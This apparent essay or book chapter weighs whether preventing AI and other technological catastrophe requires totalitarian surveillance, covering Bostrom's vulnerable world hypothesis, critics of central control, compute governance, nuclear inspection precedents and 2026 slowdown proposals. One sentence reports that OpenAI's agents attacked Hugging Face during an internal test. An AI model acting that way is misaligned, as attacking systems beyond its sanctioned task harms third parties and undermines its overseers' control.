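Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known case that preventing technological catastrophe might require totalitarian powers. He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Balls can't be put back, because a technology can't be un-invented.

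Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey, because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A ban on physics research would have failed, since somebody would have leaked the secret or rediscovered it. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, after a few cities were destroyed, governments would have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes, paid informers and perhaps executed offenders on the spot.

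His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
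- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim to have shown that it is true. He distinguishes four ways the world could be vulnerable, which would require controlling very different people.

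| Vulnerability | Bostrom's example | Who would have to be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction becomes easy | The bomb made of glass, metal and a battery | Potentially anyone |
| Powerful actors gain by causing it | A nuclear power that can strike first without fear of retaliation | A few governments and other powerful bodies |
| Many people gain by each doing a little harm | A climate far more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Millions of polluters, though punishment can come afterwards |
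| A technology hides a fatal flaw | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Whoever runs the experiment |

He considers four general remedies. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours delaying particularly dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing people's motives would not help much if destruction were easy, because a handful of killers might be enough to cause it. He suggests that halving the number of such people might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. This leaves the other two remedies, which are much stronger policing within states and much stronger global governance.

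To show what the policing could involve, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. An AI interprets the recordings, and if it detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" checks the feed and may send a drone or the police. At $140 per person per year, tags for 8 billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. Bostrom estimates that, at that price, the tags would cost less than 1% of world output.

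The AI's mistakes might be a bigger problem than the price of the tags. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use an easy bomb whatever the punishment, or at least 8,000 people worldwide. If the AI recognised 99% of 8,000 plotters and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag 7,920 plotters and about 8 million innocent people, or roughly a thousand for every plotter. Bostrom expects that after several great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. To reach even that ratio without further investigation, the AI could wrongly flag only one innocent person in ten thousand.

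Policing within each country would not be enough if one country refused to take part. Bostrom considers a germ weapon that a single person could use to kill billions. He writes that a state that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would be like a failed state that shelters terrorists. Someone would have to force that state to monitor them, and under his argument the enforcer could even be a single dominant superpower.

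He also argues that governments might have to build the system before they knew they needed it, because a dangerous recipe could spread online within hours, while a surveillance network takes years to build. They could leave most of it switched off, but he admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later ruler could simply switch it on. One of his safeguards is to make the system work only if several independent parties consent. He does not know how likely this is to succeed, and he thinks it might be worth accepting some extra risk of tyranny anyway.

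*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that if even a small chance of a black ball requires surveilling everyone on earth, people would have to give up political liberty. This is a fair worry, but Bostrom says only that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason for surveillance, with a strength roughly proportional to its chance of being true. He offers no judgement on whether that reason outweighs the dangers, several of which he mentions, including a world government that is taken over by a bad ideology and never allows another.

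### Where AI belongs in the table

Bostrom says little about AI in the paper, but in a note he puts a race to build superhuman AI in the second row. A leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing to a more reckless rival. The remedy is to control a few powerful actors. Bostrom doubts that watching ordinary citizens would help in such cases, and thinks it could make conflict between states worse.

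Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that AI could end up in the first row. He thinks too many people focus on machines that escape control, when an AI that did exactly what its user asked could design a virus for a doomsday cult. He argues that if careful companies built models that refused such requests, others would build models that didn't. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars was enough to make an existing open model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic pathogen.

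If Nielsen is right, early prevention can relieve some of the pressure for totalitarian powers. While only a few organisations can build the most dangerous systems, a government can restrict them and leave everyone else alone. Once anybody can run such a system, the government may feel that it has to watch everyone. People who fear losing their freedom therefore have a reason to support narrow controls early, provided that the controls work and stay narrow, though the critics doubt that they would do either.

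### The critics of central control

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023), a founder of the research group fast.ai, criticized a proposal to license the most powerful AI models. Several people with links to OpenAI and Google had helped write the proposal. Howard argued that nobody can make a general-purpose tool incapable of harm, just as nobody can make a pen that refuses to write blackmail notes. Licensed companies would therefore have to keep the full model to themselves and give everyone else a restricted service such as ChatGPT. If AI became extremely powerful, the few people with full access would have a huge advantage over everyone else, including the governments supposed to regulate them, and the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world.

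He also thought the rules would be unenforceable, because the chips that train models also run computer games and enthusiasts could combine their machines over the internet to train their own. He concluded that real enforcement would require bombing data centres and "global surveillance of all computers". His best evidence comes from Yo Shavit, a supporter of monitoring, who wrote that exhaustive enforcement through chips would mean policing how people use their personal computers, which Shavit considered highly unacceptable. Volunteers have since trained models together over the internet, but these models have been much smaller than the leading ones.

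Howard would regulate the use of AI but not its development, arguing that a model nobody uses cannot hurt anyone. That argument looked more convincing in 2023 than it does after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. If Howard replied that running a test is a kind of use, regulators of use would have to oversee work inside the laboratory, which is close to what he opposed.

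Adam Thierer makes a more practical objection. His 2023 R Street study, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, calls global control of AI "unwise and unlikely to work" because no major power will hold back while its rivals advance. He still thinks treaties and sanctions can help against some malicious uses, and he wants countries and developers to keep talking to one another as risks appear.

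An AI regulatory regime cannot rule the world if no major power will submit to it. It could still be both weak and tyrannical if its laws restrain honest people and miss determined cheats. Governments might then respond to each failure with a harsher law, but the claim that preventing catastrophe requires totalitarian powers holds only if nobody stops that escalation.

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, worries more about rules that succeed. In a June 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he said that people default to world government as the answer to every existential risk, and that for AI this would mean a state that controlled all computers and logged every keystroke. He compared such a state to the Antichrist, who would take power by talking constantly about Armageddon. Without dismissing the other dangers, he asked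 people who list existential risks to include a totalitarian world state, as researchers who study stable totalitarianism already do.

So far, there is little evidence for Thiel's prediction. Bostrom points out that although everyone accepted that nuclear war was possible, decades of fearing it produced only limited disarmament and no world government. Most proposals for regulating AI also don't involve logging keystrokes. Douthat suggested that Thiel's Antichrist might use the tools that Thiel's own companies were building. One of those companies, Palantir, sells software to police forces, armies and spy agencies, so governments can acquire surveillance tools without help from AI safety campaigners.

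The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most careful version of the criticism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open models. Because the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, they expect effective limits to need "increasingly draconian measures". They also argue that limits would leave everyone relying on a few models with the same weaknesses, so one attack could spread widely, as worms once did through the world's Windows computers.

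They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Their suggestions include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for likely targets of attack. They cautiously favour open models but concede that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they want governments to be ready to change course.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they apply this to safety rules based on a fear of superintelligence. But a company that builds a risky system also acts on a controversial belief, that the system is safe enough, and it exposes people who reasonably reject that belief to the risk. The O'Polkas in Chandler could have used the same principle to object to the self-driving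 cars.

### Watching people or watching machines

Whether preventing AI catastrophe would require totalitarian powers depends largely on what inspectors would have to look at. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why computing hardware is easier to control than data or code. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide. Only a few companies can make the chips, and an authority can keep them from a buyer and measure how much computing the chips do.

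The freedom tag would monitor what 8 billion people do with their hands, whereas a regulator of large data centres needs to know who is using a very large number of chips and roughly what for. The regulator could do this without monitoring private conversations, although data centres also store people's private files, and careless monitoring could expose them.

Sastry and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, list threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power among the risks of regulating computing power, and they disagree about which measures are desirable. The measures range from compulsory reports on large training runs and an international register of chips to chips that an authority could disable remotely. A tyrant could use the register to find the chips and remote control to switch off a rival's computers on election day. Such remote control would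 be a smaller version of Bostrom's "turnkey totalitarianism". The paper therefore mentions requiring several parties to approve a risky training run, and it recommends exempting small-scale computing from the rules.

Falling computing requirements threaten this compromise. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ calculations, and that one of the chips used for such models could do about 3 × 10¹⁴ a second. At full speed, one chip would have needed about 1,060 years, and about 4,200 chips would have needed three months. In practice, chips run well below full speed, so the real number was higher. If better methods cut the computing needed for the same result by two-thirds every year, the number of chips needed to train such a model in three months would fall at the same rate.

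| Years later | Chip-years needed for the same model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,060 |
| 3 | 39 |
| 6 | 1.5 |

After six years, one person with one chip could do it in about a year and a half. A regulator who still wanted to prevent it would have to look inside private homes, as Howard and Shavit feared.

Preventing AI catastrophe may not require governments to search people's garages. Anyone can now download a model better than the original GPT-4, and no government has had to make such searches as a result. If only the newest models are dangerous, regulators can raise the threshold for regulation as older ones prove manageable, while everyone else repairs software and prepares vaccines. This approach fails if some ability remains catastrophic however little it costs to build. It also fails if someone steals or publishes a finished model, because running a copy takes far less computing than training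 the original.

Even then, watching everyone would not be the only option. Howard suggests protecting the equipment an attacker would need, such as DNA printers. He considers this a much smaller and less invasive job than restricting all the world's computers. Bostrom similarly suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. Such measures would not stop every conceivable attack, but they address both men's fears well, even though those fears are very different.

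### Inspectors at the factory gate

From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, to check that it was not making missiles banned by a 1987 treaty. They could measure vehicles leaving the plant and X-ray some of the cargo, but they had no right to wander through the workshops. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same job at a plant in Utah. Both governments had agreed to the inspections by treaty, and each could retaliate if the other abused them.

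The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does something similar for nuclear material. Its inspectors check a country's records, measure its uranium and plutonium, and install cameras and seals. Countries that have accepted an additional agreement must also let inspectors take samples at undeclared sites. A government may reject a particular inspector and shield some commercial and military secrets. The inspectors cannot arrest anyone. They report to the agency's head, who answers to a board of 35 countries, and the board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council.

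These powers have not turned any country into the nuclear police state that Jungk predicted, but inspectors can misuse them. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had exceptionally broad rights of access, and in 1999 American newspapers revealed that the United States had used the mission to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

Inspection has also failed to catch or stop some governments. Before that war, Iraq ran a secret bomb programme partly at a site the IAEA regularly visited. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. The system is also unequal, because the five officially recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI treaty that let the United States and China exempt themselves would not cover the most capable developers.

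The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is weakest on the physical evidence available to inspectors. Enriching uranium leaves particles that an inspector can pick up on a cloth. A chip looks the same whether it has been used to forecast the weather or train a model, so an inspector might have to examine records or code, which companies guard closely. A stolen model fits on a few hard drives, and the thief can copy it for almost nothing. Inspectors could probably verify the number and location of large groups of chips about as well as they verify missiles, but they would find it much harder to verify what the chips had done.

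### The 2026 proposals to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

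The three steps would give power to different people. Aguirre's older proposal goes further and would have governments set hard limits on the computing used to train a model and on how fast it can run, with checks built into the hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went further still in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), suggesting a ban on owning more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

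| Proposal | New power | Over whom | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | To see the work before the public does | The companies that let them in | A company can end a voluntary arrangement, so the evaluators are the ones who need protection |
| Coordination across the industry | To decide together how fast AI improves | Customers, smaller rivals and people waiting for the benefits | Competition law, or a government that supervises the agreement |
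| Cooperation between governments | To limit companies and inspect other countries | AI companies and chip makers | Courts and elections in some of the countries |
| Aguirre's limits | To forbid training or running large models | Owners of large data centres, and their users | Courts, and a public process for changing the limits |
| The eight-chip limit | To monitor fairly small groups of chips | Many universities and small firms, and a few hobbyists | The same, plus strict rules on searches |

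None of these would require anyone to wear a camera. Only the last comes close to policing private individuals, and it sets a low threshold because of uncertainty about how little computing would be enough for disaster. Aguirre points out that countries have already refused to develop some technologies, such as human cloning, and did so without watching everybody. Cloning, however, offered much less money and military power than AI does.

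Coordination by the companies may be the least accountable of the five. A few rich firms agreeing to slow down are hard to tell apart from a cartel keeping out newcomers, and Olson would expect them to organise much more easily than the people affected. Such an agreement could break American competition law even if the firms meant well. A government could permit it if the firms published their reasons and let smaller rivals object.

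### Keeping a restriction accountable

The United States has already given officials a temporary power to prevent a catastrophe. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, including a section on business records that was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress kept renewing it. A secret court ruled that this section let the National Security Agency collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Most Americans learned this only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked the court's order. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, and the section lapsed in 2020.

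Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) uses the surveillance of that period as a warning for AI policy. It accepts that the terrorists were real but argues that the loss of liberty was not worth it, and it calls for testing both how large a risk is and whether a safeguard works. The expiry date alone did little good, because voters could not object to a power they did not know about. A limit on AI training would need both an expiry date and a public record of how officials interpreted and used it. Officials could keep dangerous technical details secret without keeping the law itself secret.

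Someone also has to decide how dangerous AI is. *Democratising Risk* argues that scholars who study human extinction should state their moral and factual assumptions openly and let the public share in the judgement. A legislature could set the limit after hearing experts who disagree, and an agency could enforce it. A company that thought the agency had made a mistake could go to court, and so could people who thought it had been too lenient, as the NRDC did over lead. The inspectors should not be the people who can shut down a data centre, and neither group should have access to private messages.

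The limit should apply to large organisations and their equipment, and officials should need a new law to extend it to individuals. If training became so cheap that the limit no longer worked, the agency's power would shrink until the legislature had publicly debated whether to extend the limit to chips in people's homes. This could leave a dangerous gap, and Bostrom would say there might be no time to fill it. But a rule that expanded automatically as the technology changed would give officials the right to search homes without anyone having voted for it.

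Foreigners are harder to include. Even a law fully accountable to Americans would give the woman in Lima no say. A treaty could give Peru a seat on the body that sets the limits, as the IAEA's members choose some of the countries on its board. She would then have a very small say in the decision, if Peru's government listened to her.
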